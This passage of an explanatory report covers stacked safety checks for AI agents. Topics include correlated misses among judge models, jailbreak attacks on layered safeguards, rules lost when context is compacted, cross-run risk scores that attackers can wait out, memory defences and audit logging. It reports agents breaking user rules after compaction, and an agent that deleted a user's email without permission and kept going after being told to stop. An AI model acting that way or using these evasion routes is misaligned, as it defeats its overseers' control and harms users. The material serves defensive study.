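The two judges together are therefore equivalent to 1.32 independent layers instead of 2. The rule layer and Opus together are equivalent to 2.06. A value slightly above 2 means that they shared slightly fewer misses than chance would predict, which can easily happen with only seven joint misses.

The score has a floor because a stack can't miss more than its best check does alone. The lowest possible value is

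*n_min = ln(smallest m) ÷ ln g*,

which applies when the best check's misses are all among the other checks' misses. If the miss rates are equal, as with Haiku and Opus, the floor is 1. But suppose one check misses 5% and another misses 50%, including everything the first one misses. The weaker check then adds nothing, yet *g* is 0.158 and the pair scores 1.62. A high score can thus reflect unequal checks instead of independent ones, so it needs to be read alongside its floor.

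If *review* counts as a miss, any two of the four judges are equivalent to 1.22 to 1.44 independent layers, and all four together to only 1.65. The rule layer plus one judge is equivalent to 1.86 to 2.09. Changing the supplier helped little, as pairs that included the DeepSeek judge reached only 1.26 to 1.34.

### Accurate checks and useful checks

Companies usually test a check by itself, but its miss rate in such a test is a poor measure of what it adds to a stack. Yang took each possible group of three judges, collected the harmful actions that all three missed, and counted how many of these another check would catch. The totals below combine the four groups, so one action can count more than once. *Review* counts as a miss.

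| Added check | Miss rate alone | Extra catches |
|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rule layer with additional cloud rules | 11.1% | 86 |
| Fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| Simple list of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The additional cloud rules cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that the judges had missed. Almost all of the improvement came from one set of cases, in which every judge already caught every action that the new rules caught. A test of the rule layer alone would have made the new rules look worthwhile. On its own, the fourth judge missed about as much as the rule layer, but it added only a quarter as many catches.

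Even when checks fail independently, a rule layer can miss many harmful actions outside the scope its rules were written for. The actions came from three sets. The rule layer missed about 6% of the harmful actions in two of them, but its developers had tuned it on one and added rules when cases in the other exposed a gap. The third set, on topics such as cloud accounts and software deployment, lay outside the rules' intended scope, and the layer missed 46 of its 87 harmful actions (52.9%). Even if those misses were unrelated to a judge's, the layer would still let through about half of what the judge missed. The office assistant's company would see the same drop in coverage if it gave the agent a new tool and kept the old rules.

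### Whether a request for review counts as a catch

The verdict *review* corresponds to *ask* in the earlier examples. It neither runs the action nor stops it, so the miss rate depends on whether an evaluator counts it as a catch or a miss. The GPT-5.5 judge returned *review* on 47 of the 560 harmful actions, far more than any other check. Yang found that five conclusions changed with the counting rule, and in each case this judge looked better when *review* counted as a catch.

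| Measurement | *Review* counts as a catch | *Review* counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's miss rate alone | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Correlation of its misses with other judges' | 0.15 to 0.25 | At least 0.33 |
| Extra catches when added to the three Claude judges | 21 | 13 |
| Equivalent layers when paired with a Claude judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |
| Comparisons in which the rule layer plus a judge significantly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

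Yang describes all five as reversals, although several are changes of degree. The clearest reversal is the first, where the most accurate judge becomes an ordinary one.

The right counting rule depends on how the people who receive the requests respond. If they approve a share *h* of the harmful actions sent to them, GPT-5.5's effective miss rate is 1.4% + 8.4% × *h*. In Anthropic's experiment with professional testers, people approved 86.4% of clearly dangerous commands. At that rate, the effective miss rate would be about 8.7%, close to the stricter figure. More careful reviewers would lower it, but counting every request as a catch assumes that reviewers reject every harmful action.

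### A model version that nobody requested

Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for one of the study's judges, but the older Opus 4.8 answered in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of this was the model name Yang had recorded for each call.

The substitutions were uneven. The older model judged 79% of the harmful actions in the set on cloud systems but 32% in the rule layer's tuning set, so differences in results between the sets could have come from the models. Yang had planned to use only the model that answered most batches, but this would have kept only 279 of the 560 harmful actions, so the main results include both. Neither model's misses were clearly correlated with the rule layer's.

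In a repeat with fixed model versions, the individual miss rates changed considerably. Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 harmful actions, compared with Sonnet 5's earlier 95, but it stopped 76 of 379 harmless actions, up from 4. The data was also collected under different conditions, so the version may not explain the whole change. Two judges still missed many of the same actions, while the rule layer and a judge did not. A company could therefore rely more on this pattern than on any particular miss rate, and would need to record the model version on every call to notice when its own rates may have changed.

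### The limits of the evidence for independence

The small correlation between the rule layer and the judges doesn't prove that they fail independently. Yang set a test in advance using the *odds ratio*, which is 1 when two checks' misses are unrelated. To pass, the whole 90% confidence interval had to lie between 0.5 and 2. None of the four pairs of rule layer and judge passed. For the rule layer and Opus, the interval ran from 0.37 to 1.79, which is compatible with anything from a fairly strong negative association to a moderate positive one.

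The difference between the two kinds of pair is clearest when the three sets are combined. Within each set, the rule layer's pairs scored higher, but the uncertainty intervals overlapped. All three sets came from Yang's project. On 558 risky shell scripts collected by another team, every check missed most of them, and the rule layer's pairs were only 43% to 49% of the way from complete overlap to independence.

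More importantly, nobody was trying to defeat the checks, which were tested on a fixed collection of harmful actions. An attacker can look for actions that every check misses, so a joint miss rate of 1.3% on such a collection may be a poor predictor of the rate under a deliberate attack.

### Shared difficulty and shared weaknesses

Two checks can miss the same actions without having the same weakness, simply because some actions are hard for any check. Suppose 80% of harmful messages are easy, and each of two checks misses 2% of them. The other 20% are hard, and each check misses 42%. Within each group the checks fail independently. Each misses 10% overall, but together they miss

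0.8 × 0.02² + 0.2 × 0.42² = 3.6%,

not 1%. In general, for two checks with the same profile, *M = m² + Var(d)*, where *d* is the probability that a check misses a given message. The more the messages vary in difficulty, the more the misses coincide. As Yang notes, Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that such variation alone can make independently built programs fail together.

Why judges miss the same cases matters when a company chooses its next check. A different kind of check might not have a weakness that two judges share, but it may help much less if the cases are hard for everyone. Yang attributed between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses to difficulty. The figure depended on which other checks Yang used to measure difficulty and on how *review* was counted, so the study doesn't settle the cause.

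*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) studied the same question with a deliberate attacker. It tested seven safeguards against *jailbreaks*, prompts meant to make a model answer harmful requests. An automated search adapted its prompts to each safeguard, so two safeguards faced different prompts for the same request. The correlation between their failures therefore shows whether the same requests got past both, not whether both would fail on the same prompt.

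They also ran the search several times with no safeguard in place. Success on each request correlated between these runs at 0.62 on average. The highest correlation between any two safeguards was 0.646, which is 0.026 higher, while the three estimates without safeguards varied by 0.094. The experiment therefore gives no sign that the failures of any two safeguards are more correlated than the attack's successes across two runs with no safeguard.

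Much of the agreement between safeguards came from the requests themselves. Once Alotaibi and Ahmed accounted for how readily the unprotected model answered each request, the average correlation fell 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. These figures exclude pairs with the strongest safeguard, a separate classifier that blocked almost everything. On a model that refused harmful requests more often, the reduction was 34%.

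The design can't show that similar mechanisms caused the remaining correlation. The benchmark or the automated grading could also have caused it, and separating these explanations would require keeping the safeguards fixed while changing the model they protect. The result also doesn't show that the safeguards fail independently, because their failures still coincided far more often than they would by chance.

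When the researchers gave the safeguards the same 800 prompts, two safeguards had a correlation of 1 because neither blocked any prompts and both returned the unprotected model's answers. A high correlation can therefore mean that two checks are blocking nothing, which a comparison with the unprotected model would reveal.

The measured strength of the best safeguard, the classifier, also depended on the attack method. It let 3% of attacks succeed under the main search method and 19% under another method that tried one thirtieth as many prompts. Separate tests of the other six safeguards suggested that 47% of attacks would get past all six. When the search attacked the six together, 57% succeeded, compared with 65% against the best of the six alone. Adding the other five therefore reduced the success rate by 8 percentage points, less than half the 18-point reduction suggested by the separate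 tests.

### False alarms in an assembled stack

Overlap between the checks' false alarms should reduce the combined total. In one case, Yang found that the rule layer and the DeepSeek judge each stopped 17 of 246 harmless actions, including six that both stopped. Together they stopped 28, or 11.4%, slightly below the 13.3% expected if they failed independently. The sample is too small to support a much stronger conclusion.

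Alotaibi and Ahmed measured false alarms across a whole stack, using 100 harmless prompts. They counted a false alarm whenever the user got no answer, whether a safeguard blocked the prompt or the model refused it.

| Seven safeguards | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|
| Expected if refusals were independent | 81% |
| Refused by at least one safeguard in separate tests | 60% |
| Refused by the assembled stack | 83% |

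Overlap would have kept the rate at 60%, but the assembled stack also refused 23 prompts that no safeguard refused by itself. Two of the seven safeguards do more than allow or block a prompt. One adds instructions to the model, and the other has it answer several altered copies of the prompt. Together, they caused refusals that neither caused alone, and they changed the model's behaviour before other safeguards examined it. The formula for *F* can't predict this effect because it assumes that each check gives the same verdict in the stack as it does by itself.

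Most of the extra refusals gave no measurable protection. The classifier alone let 3.0% of attacks through and refused 26% of the harmless prompts. All seven safeguards together let 2.3% through, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and refused 83%. The protected model was a small one from 2023 that refused 8% of the harmless prompts even without safeguards, so the exact rates won't carry over to current products. But a company that tested each safeguard separately would have expected the full stack to refuse 60% of harmless prompts, and would have found the other 23 percentage points only by testing all seven together.

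## Memory that deletes rules or outlasts the checks

The arithmetic for stacked checks treats each action separately. But an agent carries text between actions and between runs, which creates two opposite conflicts. During a long run, the harness may shorten the text and drop a rule that the model was following. Across runs, harmful text or an outdated approval can stay in memory, while the checks start each run with no record of earlier ones.

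### How a summary removes a rule

The *context window* is the amount of text a language model can read at once. When a run nears this limit, the harness usually has a model summarise the work so far, discards the older text and continues from the summary. This process, called *context compaction*, lets an agent work for hours, but anything the summary omits is lost unless it also exists somewhere else.

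In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested what happens to rules that exist only in the text that compaction shortens. The opening example closely resembles the office assistant. A company's assistant has a standing rule against sending mail outside the company, and it correctly refuses to send a contract to an outside lawyer. It then works through several thousand tokens of other material. After compaction, someone repeats the request and the assistant sends the contract.

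Each test had a rule, a long series of harmless tasks, and a final request that the agent could fulfil only by breaking the rule. The request included everything the agent needed, so missing information could not explain a refusal. Software inspected the agent's tool call, for instance to check whether a recipient's address was outside the company. Chen ran nine such tests three times on each of seven models under each of seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes.

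No model broke a rule while the full text was available. After one compaction, the violation rate was 30%, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. When the agents had no rule, the rate was 47%, so one compaction undid almost two-thirds of the rules' effect.

For five of the models, a language model judged whether each summary still contained the rule. The agents broke the rule in none of the 90 episodes where the summary kept it and in 38% of the 315 where it did not. Some of these episodes included deliberate interference with the summary. In 81 episodes without interference, a panel of three judges found nearly the same violation rates, 0% when the summary kept the rule and 40% when it did not. The summary kept the rule in only 18 of those 81 episodes.

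Long texts can make models less reliable even without compaction, so Chen also tested length separately. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule when given an unshortened text of 5,900 tokens. When given a summary that omitted the rule, it broke the rule in 60% of episodes. The rate returned to 0% when Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

### Exchanging the summarising and acting models

The model that writes the summary can differ from the one that acts on it. Chen tested combinations of three models in both roles, with 15 episodes for each combination.

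| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM rarely broke a rule when it worked from its own summaries, but it broke one in about half the episodes when another model had written them. The summariser matters more than the agent, but Chen goes too far in concluding that only the summariser matters. With DeepSeek's summaries, DeepSeek broke the rule almost three times as often as Claude did.

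A company that tests only the acting model could therefore miss most of the risk. If it later switches to a cheaper model for summaries, the agent may start breaking rules even though its own model and instructions have not changed.

### Company rules and general safety norms

Five of the nine tasks used company rules that a model could not guess, such as writing only in English or spending no more than $100. The other four used general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Compaction raised violations of the company rules by 50 percentage points on average, but violations of the general norms by only 6 points. Models learn in training to refuse many plainly harmful requests, so they often refuse even after the written rule is gone.

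The effect was largest for the English-only rule (67 points) and the ban on outside mail (62 points). It was 14 points for deleting a production database and zero for switching off audit logging. A safety test of obviously dangerous requests would therefore have missed most of the problem.

The place where the rule was stored also mattered. Chen gave three models the same company rules in four different places:

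| Place of the rule | Increase in violations after compaction |
|---|---|
| System message, which the harness keeps unchanged | 0 points |
| Standing instruction from the user | 50 points |
| Saved memory | 45 points |
| Result of a tool call | 33 points |

The office assistant's rule on outside mail would be much safer in the system message than in a saved note. A permission rule in software would be safer still, because it checks the address without reading the conversation. But a user who says halfway through a task that a file is confidential normally cannot edit the system message or the permission rules.

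Chen deliberately used short summaries, and the results depend on their length. As the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule dropped from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Violations also rose with repeated compaction, reaching 78% after four rounds. A method that always keeps the oldest message produced no violations, but the rule was at the beginning in these tests, and the method would not protect an instruction given later.

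### Pinning rules outside the summary

Chen's remedy is *constraint pinning*. The harness copies each rule into a separate store that compaction cannot change, restores the exact wording after every compaction, and checks that the new text still contains it. This reduced violations to 0% for all seven models. The pinned rule took about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a text of 10,000 tokens or more.

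Pinning did not make the agents overcautious. In 84 episodes with permitted requests, such as mail to an internal address, they completed 99%, compared with 90% when the rule was in the unshortened text. They also followed a pinned rule listed among 15 irrelevant ones.

The harness can pin only the rules it recognises. Chen's method works for rules that someone can quote, but not for unstated expectations. A remark such as "the client hasn't seen this yet" may be a prohibition, background or both. If a language model decides which remarks to pin, it can make the same mistake as the model that writes the summary.

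A pinned rule is also text that the model still has to interpret. Someone who can put text in front of the agent can make a summary more likely to omit a rule, and can sometimes defeat a pinned one by imitating the operator. Chen therefore recommends sending genuine rule changes to the harness through a separate channel. The company also needs to remove outdated pinned rules, since compaction will no longer delete them by accident.

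### Rule loss in real sessions

Chen always followed compaction with a request that conflicted with the rule, so the 30% figure does not estimate how often compaction causes trouble in ordinary work. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) come closer to estimating this in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. They extracted 269 constraints that users had set in 44 real sessions with coding agents, and had a language model judge whether the next summary preserved each one.

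| Type of constraint | Missing from the summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work, such as pausing for review between phases | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | 36.8% |
| All constraints | 19% |

A judge from a different model family put the overall loss at 24.5%, again with far greater losses for working methods and limits than for features. Salle and colleagues suggest that models write down what they need to continue the task, and that they often need the prohibitions only to continue it correctly. In a separate set of long programming tasks, the models dropped many of the constraints that should persist, even though the instructions for the summary explicitly asked for them.

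Those tasks came from ProgramBench, in which an agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy it can run but not read. Three rules forbid copying the original, using the internet and submitting work that is not original. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Each new summary drew on the previous one, so a rule could not return once it was lost. The average number of missing rules per summary ranged from 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

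Task scores barely reflected these losses. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether compaction began at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000, although GPT-5.4 went through about 15 compactions per run at the lower threshold and 2 at the higher one. The goal in these benchmarks never changes, and the agent's work stays on disk, so after a compaction the agent can reread its files to see what it has built. The files do not record what it was forbidden to do.

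Salle and colleagues also rescored the runs on two benchmarks, giving zero to any run that broke a rule. The original scores stayed within 0.07 of the average for each task, however many compactions a run had. The stricter scores fell from 0.03 below the average in runs without compaction to 0.28 below it in runs with 32 or more. Runs with more compactions also tend to be longer, which gives the agent more time to break a rule, so the decline doesn't prove that compaction caused the violations.

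A more direct comparison was inconclusive. After a ProgramBench summary dropped a rule, agents broke it before the next compaction in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%). When the summary kept the rule, they broke it in 3 of 1,040 cases (0.3%). In the real sessions, agents broke 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that became relevant again (29%), compared with 26 of 137 preserved ones (19%). Both differences could easily be due to chance. In 10 of the 12 ProgramBench runs where Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule, it first did so before any compaction.

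These findings are compatible with Chen's. Chen's short summaries lost rules more often, in 63 of 81 episodes (78%) compared with 19% in the real sessions. A lost rule also does harm only if a later step conflicts with it, and half of the rules lost in the real sessions never came up again. An agent's risk therefore depends partly on how often its rules apply. A ban on outside mail, for example, applies every time an employee asks the office assistant to write to a customer.

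### Whether compaction caused the inbox deletions

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, reported that an agent running on OpenClaw had started deleting her email without permission (Fortune, 2026). In a post that Willison reproduced on his blog, Yue wrote that she had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Yue wrote that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, during which the agent lost the instruction.

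This explanation is plausible, because summaries often lose a user's instructions about what not to do. But it comes from Yue, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes it to her instead of stating it as fact. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* complicates it by reporting that Yue had earlier tried to delete all instructions telling the agent to be proactive, and thought she might have missed one. Compaction is the likely cause of the lost instruction, though nobody has confirmed this, and it doesn't readily explain why the agent carried on after she repeatedly told it to stop.

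An approval step outside the model would have helped whatever the cause. *Ensuring proper AI security controls* (Lambert, 2026) describes one in a home-built personal assistant, where the harness holds every tool call for the user's confirmation unless the tool is labeled read-only. Lambert argues that this would have stopped Yue's agent. It probably would have, although cleaning up a large inbox could require hundreds of confirmations and cause approval fatigue. Lambert's assistant reduces the number of confirmations by showing up to six similar changes together.

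### Checks that start again with every run

The opposite conflict arises when an agent works through a series of tasks without supervision. The office assistant might handle a queue of requests overnight, each in a separate run. Its notes carry over between runs, but its checks may not. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Does Not Compose*, studied this using the four-layer design of SafeHarness. When a run ends, the harness resets its record of recent violations, the stricter checking they triggered, and its permits for risky tools. An agent that behaved suspiciously in one run therefore starts the next without the stricter checking.

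Even a small failure rate adds up over many runs. If a harmful action gets through in a share *ε* of runs and the runs are independent, the probability of at least one failure in *N* runs is

*P = 1 − (1 − ε)^N*.

A defence that fails in 5% of runs has a 51.2% chance of failing at least once in 14 runs (1 − 0.95¹⁴).

The calculation assumes that each run brings a new chance of failure at the same rate. Wu and colleagues point out that this is wrong for a fixed rule, which blocks the same request every time. The assumption did not fit their measurements either. With SafeHarness-style protection alone, attacks succeeded in 2.9% of five-run sequences and in 6.2% of both ten-run and twenty-run sequences. A constant rate that gives 2.9% after five runs would give about 11% after twenty.

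### Patterns that a single run does not reveal

A check that examines each run alone can't detect some problems. Suppose a manager refuses a request to send a price list to a supplier, and the next day the request returns to the queue with an approval attached. The assistant may send the list only if the manager gave that approval after the refusal. If the check's input shows only that an approval exists, the input is the same whether the approval is valid or outdated, so blocking 90% of the outdated approvals would also block 90% of the valid ones.

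Wu and colleagues prove more generally that if everything a monitor receives during a series of runs has the same probability distribution in the harmful and the harmless case, its detection rate must equal its false-alarm rate. Using a more capable model or storing the same input for longer doesn't help, because the input contains nothing that separates the two cases. The monitor needs additional evidence, which in this example could be a register of the dates of refusals and approvals.

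The proof does not cover every check that starts afresh, because memory may load text from earlier runs into the current one, and that text may contain the missing evidence. Wu and colleagues therefore make identical input a separate assumption, since resetting the checks does not always guarantee it.

### Why a fading risk score can be waited out

One obvious improvement is to carry a risk score from run to run and let it fade, so that one incident does not restrict the agent forever. In each run, the harness keeps the higher of the new risk and a fraction of the old score:

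*R_i = max(r_i, γR_(i−1))*,

where *r_i* is the risk found in run *i* and *γ* is the fraction that remains.

Suppose a suspicious event sets the score at 0.8, the score keeps 70% of its value after each quiet run, and the gate blocks a sensitive task at 0.5 or above. After one quiet run the score is 0.56 and the gate still blocks the task. After two it is 0.39 and the gate allows it. Someone who wants the task to go through only has to wait for two quiet runs. That wait depends only on the three numbers, so it is the same whether an agent makes ten runs or ten thousand.

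Wu and colleagues built LoopHarness, which sits outside the single-run checks and keeps its own state between runs. Its risk score normally falls over time, but certain events lock it so it cannot fall. These include a refused request that returns without a new approval, a forged source label, and altered memory. A high score alone does not trigger the lock, and neither does a reviewer's uncertainty or an action with serious consequences, since an authorised deletion can be drastic without being suspicious.

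Wu and colleagues compared three versions of the score using the values above, with 200 attack sequences for each combination. The percentages are the shares of attacks that succeeded.

| Risk score | After 1 quiet run | After 2 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset after each run | 97.5% | 95.5% | 97.5% |
| Fading | 0% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| Locked | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LoopHarness also has a budget for irreversible actions that break its declared rules or accompany evidence of an attack. The count of these actions never resets during a series of runs. With a budget of *B* and at most *m* irreversible actions per run, the agent can take no more than *B + m − 1* irreversible actions that break the rules. If the budget is 3 and each run allows 2, the limit is 4, however many runs follow. The count uses no language model, so a deceived model can't raise the limit. The budget doesn't cover actions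 that follow the declared rules but that the operator would have refused, so LoopHarness still relies on a model to detect those.

### What the persistent risk state achieves and costs

In the main test, Wu and colleagues ran 1,000 attack sequences in which the final action looked like ordinary work. The attacks succeeded 88.4% to 97.6% of the time under five comparison designs, and 0.1% of the time under LoopHarness. LoopHarness completed 96.9% of the matching harmless tasks, compared with 97.4% for an agent without protection.

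The design of the test accounts for much of this gap. Each of the five attack types broke a condition that a particular part of LoopHarness enforces, and the comparison designs lacked the evidence to check that condition. The results show that LoopHarness enforces its own conditions, but they provide little evidence about attacks its designers didn't expect. On other attacks, in tasks the designers had not used for tuning, the gap was much smaller, with 6.2% for single-run checks and 0% for LoopHarness. All of these tests used one agent model.

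Wu and colleagues also removed the parts of LoopHarness one at a time, expecting each removal to let through only one type of attack. But without the part that enforces limits, the waiting attack succeeded 97% of the time. The risk score was still there and remained high, but nothing acted on it, so a company that tested only whether the score was correct would have found no fault.

The lock has a serious drawback because nothing in the tested system can release it. On ordinary work without a trigger, LoopHarness completed every task and made no unnecessary stops. When an attacker's only aim was to trigger the lock, LoopHarness never completed all the tasks in a sequence, while an unprotected agent always did. LoopHarness also recorded no forced stops in these sequences, and a forced stop is what would have referred the problem to an operator. The agent could therefore remain restricted without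 anyone being told why.

An honest mistake could have the same effect, for example if an employee resubmits a refused request and forgets to get a new approval. Wu and colleagues recommend an authenticated way to clear the lock for a specific purpose. At the office assistant's company, an administrator could review that one request and clear it without lifting other restrictions. The gate would then reopen because of a decision rather than elapsed time, but somebody would have to be available to make that decision.

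### What memory defences cost without an attack

Companies can also screen what goes into memory and what comes out. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, measured the downsides of four such defences on harmless traffic. The test ran three times on five long conversations, which had 750 turns and 255 questions in total. The same model did the screening and answered the questions.

| Defence | Extra tokens | Harmless content withheld |
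|---|---|---|
| List of attack phrases, applied before storage | 0% | None of 2,250 turns |
| Source check, applied before storage | 0% | None of 2,250 turns |
| Model that screens turns before storage | 1.5% | 9 of 2,250 turns (0.4%) |
| Model that screens memories when the agent retrieves them | 3.0% | 169 of 7,650 memories judged (2.2%) |
| All four together | 4.5% | 9 turns and 101 memories |

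The source check's perfect result means little, because the conversations had no source labels and the check treated every turn as coming from the user. Screening at retrieval had the widest effect, withholding at least one memory for 14.9% of the questions. In a blind audit of 50 withheld memories, only 2 contained anything that justified withholding them. Of the other 48, 26 were relevant to the question.

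This barely affected accuracy, which changed by +0.6 percentage points with retrieval screening (95% confidence interval −2.6 to +3.8). Most questions didn't require the missing memory, and only 3 of the 26 relevant omissions in the audit turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Bhowmik attributes the false alarms partly to missing context, since the screening model judged each short memory without the question or the conversation it came from. The model also judged a memory again each time the agent retrieved it, so the same mistake could recur.

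These were memories of everyday conversation, and the study did not measure what happens when the withheld memory is a rule. The office assistant's memory could include a note that a file must stay inside the company. If the screening model discarded the note as suspicious, the agent would proceed without it, as it would after a bad summary. A defence against harmful memories would then cause the rule loss that pinning is meant to prevent.

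Stacking the four defences caused a different fault during development. Bhowmik had built each defence as a wrapper, a layer of software around the next component. The retrieval screen was built to access the memory store directly, but in the stack it was connected to another wrapper, so it failed on every question. Bhowmik noticed the fault easily because the program crashed, and fixed it before the reported runs. If the screen had returned an empty list, the agent would have answered without any memories and the results might have looked valid. A test of the full stack should therefore include a question that the agent can answer only from memory.

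In the final runs, stacking the defences showed no additional loss of accuracy, and the extra tokens each defence used simply added up. The screens that act before storage blocked only three turns per repetition, so these runs provide little evidence of how the defences interact when they block more often.

### Memory as evidence and memory as authority

Memory is most dangerous when an agent relies on a note about an earlier decision instead of making a new one. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam et al., 2026) points out that an agent may skip a check because its memory contains a record that the check was completed. This saves time if the record is true and still applies, but the model usually can't verify either from the record.

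Suppose the office assistant's memory contains the sentence "The employee approved sending unpaid invoices to the accountant." The employee approved only one message, with one attachment, to one address. The note omits these limits, so it looks like a general permission. Since then, the company may have changed accountants or the employee may have left. The sentence could also have come from an outside email that the assistant summarised. The note still helps the assistant find the right recipient and prepare a suitable draft.

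| Stored note | What it can inform | What still has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| The accountant's address | The recipient that the model proposes | The permission rule checks the address |
| The employee approved last quarter's invoices | The wording and format of the new draft | The employee approves the new message |
| A filter found no bank details in the customer list | Where a reviewer starts looking | The filter scans the current version |
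| A certain file is confidential | A question to the employee before sharing it | The gate waits for the answer |

The gate should keep valid approvals in its own record, which the model can't write to. Lambert's assistant does this with a server-issued code that covers one exact change and expires, as an approval does in UT Austin's procedure. If the model's memory contains an approval that the server has no record of, the change does not run.

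Unlike the others, the note about the confidential file adds a restriction. If it is wrong, the employee loses a little time answering an unnecessary question, whereas a false note that grants permission could let a message leave the company. Wu and colleagues build this difference into LoopHarness, which can lower a stored entry's trust level automatically but raises it only with a signed authorisation. Restrictions still need a limit, since enough false ones could stop the assistant's work.

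If the assistant forgets an approval, the employee only has to approve the message again, but if it forgets a prohibition, it may send a prohibited message. The company should therefore turn prohibitions into permission rules wherever software can test them, and pin the rest.

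## What the log records and what it misses

The gate's record of approvals is one part of a larger log. An agent's run is *auditable* if a reviewer who wasn't present can establish from the log what each component received and decided, which version of which rule it applied, and what happened next. Most ordinary records meet only part of this standard. A chat transcript includes the agent's words but not the filter's verdicts, and a mail server's log shows that a message was delivered but not why the gate allowed it.

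### A minimal record

The content filter denied the draft settlement for the outside lawyer because of an account number. If that denial takes precedence, the employee removes the number, and the agent tries again, the log would need at least the following fields, shown with invented values.

| Field | First draft | Revised draft |
|---|---|---|
| Action number and time | 4101, 10:02 | 4102, 10:09 |
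| Agent and user | Office assistant 3.2 for employee 18 | Same |
| Model that answered | Name and version from the response | Same |
| Data read beforehand | Settlement file, version 5 | Settlement file, version 6 |
| Proposed action | Email to the lawyer, digest a91f | Email to the lawyer, digest 5c07 |
| Role rule, version 12 | Received sender and recipient: *allow* | *Allow* |
| Recipient rule, version 7 | Received recipient: *ask* | *Ask* |
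| Content filter, version 31 | Received text and attachment: *deny*, account number | *Allow* |
| Gate, deny-wins rule, version 2 | *Deny* | *Ask* |
| Human decision | None requested | Employee 18 approved digest 5c07 at 10:11 |
| Outcome | Not sent, agent informed | Mail server accepted the message at 10:11 |

The harness should write each row as soon as the verdict or result arrives, and rows for the same action should share an action number. If it wrote only one entry at the end, a crash before then could erase the history of the whole action.

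If the log recorded only the gate's decision, the reviewer would see that the first attempt was denied, but not that the filter alone had stopped the message, and could not count how often this happens. A gate that stops at the first denial creates a similar gap, because the remaining checks never run. The log therefore needs separate values for *not run*, *not applicable* and *error*. Otherwise a missing verdict could be mistaken for a clean one, as can happen in OpenAI's Guardrails library when a check fails to start.

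A version number is useful only as long as the company keeps the matching rule text. The model version has to come from each response, because in Yang's experiment a per-call field was often the only sign that an older model had answered. The entry for a human decision also needs the reviewer's name. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* points out that companies often offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight, and that the actual evidence is who the reviewer is, what authority they have and what triggers an intervention.

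Microsoft publishes the fields in its audit records for Copilot, its family of AI assistants. They include the agent's version, the model's name and version, and every file or message the assistant accessed, with its sensitivity label and whether the assistant read, created or modified it. They also include a flag for attempted jailbreaks and details of any policy that Copilot referred to. The common fields Microsoft lists don't include the separate verdicts of several checks or a person's approval, so a company would have to record those itself.

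### The Copilot fault of July 2025

Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, by Zack Korman, describes a fault in the audit log for Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can search and summarise a company's files. When a user asked for a summary of a file, the log's field for accessed files normally showed that Copilot had accessed it. If the user also asked Copilot not to link to the file, Copilot still summarised it, but the field didn't show the access.

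Korman noticed this on 4 July 2025 while testing a product that relies on the audit log, and reported it to Microsoft. By 10 July the behaviour had changed, and Microsoft announced a full fix for 17 August. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* then tested a request that ruled out links and references, and found the files in the audit record.

The fault and its repair are well supported, but several details are not. Korman calls the log "empty", while Office 365 IT Pros describes an audit event without the file's name. If the second description is right, a reviewer could still have seen that the user was working with Copilot at the time. Because the fault first appeared by chance during ordinary testing, Korman infers that most customers' logs from before 18 August are probably incomplete. That is plausible, but Korman had no surviving screenshot of an accidental case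 and gives no count of missing records. The gap may have lasted at least a year, since Michael Bargury had presented errors in the logging of AI file access at a security conference in August 2024, according to heise online's *AI assistant*. Korman reports that Microsoft had no plans to inform its customers.

Korman gives no technical cause. The common explanation is that the software wrote the record when it displayed a link instead of when it read the document. This explanation comes from an anonymous commenter in a discussion copied on frontpage. It fits the symptom, but so does another commenter's suggestion that Copilot had read the file's text from a search index and never opened the file.

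Both explanations imply that the system should write the log entry at the point where data enters the model's context. An agent may read ten files and mention two, or read one and refuse to answer. The user's wording, the model and the formatting software can each cause the answer to omit a file that the agent has read. Text can't reach the model without passing through the step that adds it to the context, so logging there meets Anderson's requirement that a control must always run. Logging only when files are opened would miss text from an index. For that text, the index has to report which documents the passages came from.

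This could make the log very large, since a search for the company's name might match a million documents. A workable limit is to record only the documents from which the model received any text, not those the search engine merely compared. However, Office 365 IT Pros relays a warning from the law firm Redgrave that opposing parties in a lawsuit could demand every file on such a list, including files that Copilot consulted only briefly.

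### Tamper-evident chains

Companies also need to know that nobody has changed the log afterwards. A common method gives each entry a *tag* that depends on the entry and on the tag before it:

*t_i = MAC_K(t_(i−1) ‖ e_i)*.

Here *e_i* is the *i*th entry, ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end, and *t_0* is a fixed starting value. *MAC* is a message authentication code, a function that turns data of any length into a short tag that, in practice, only someone with the secret key *K* can compute.

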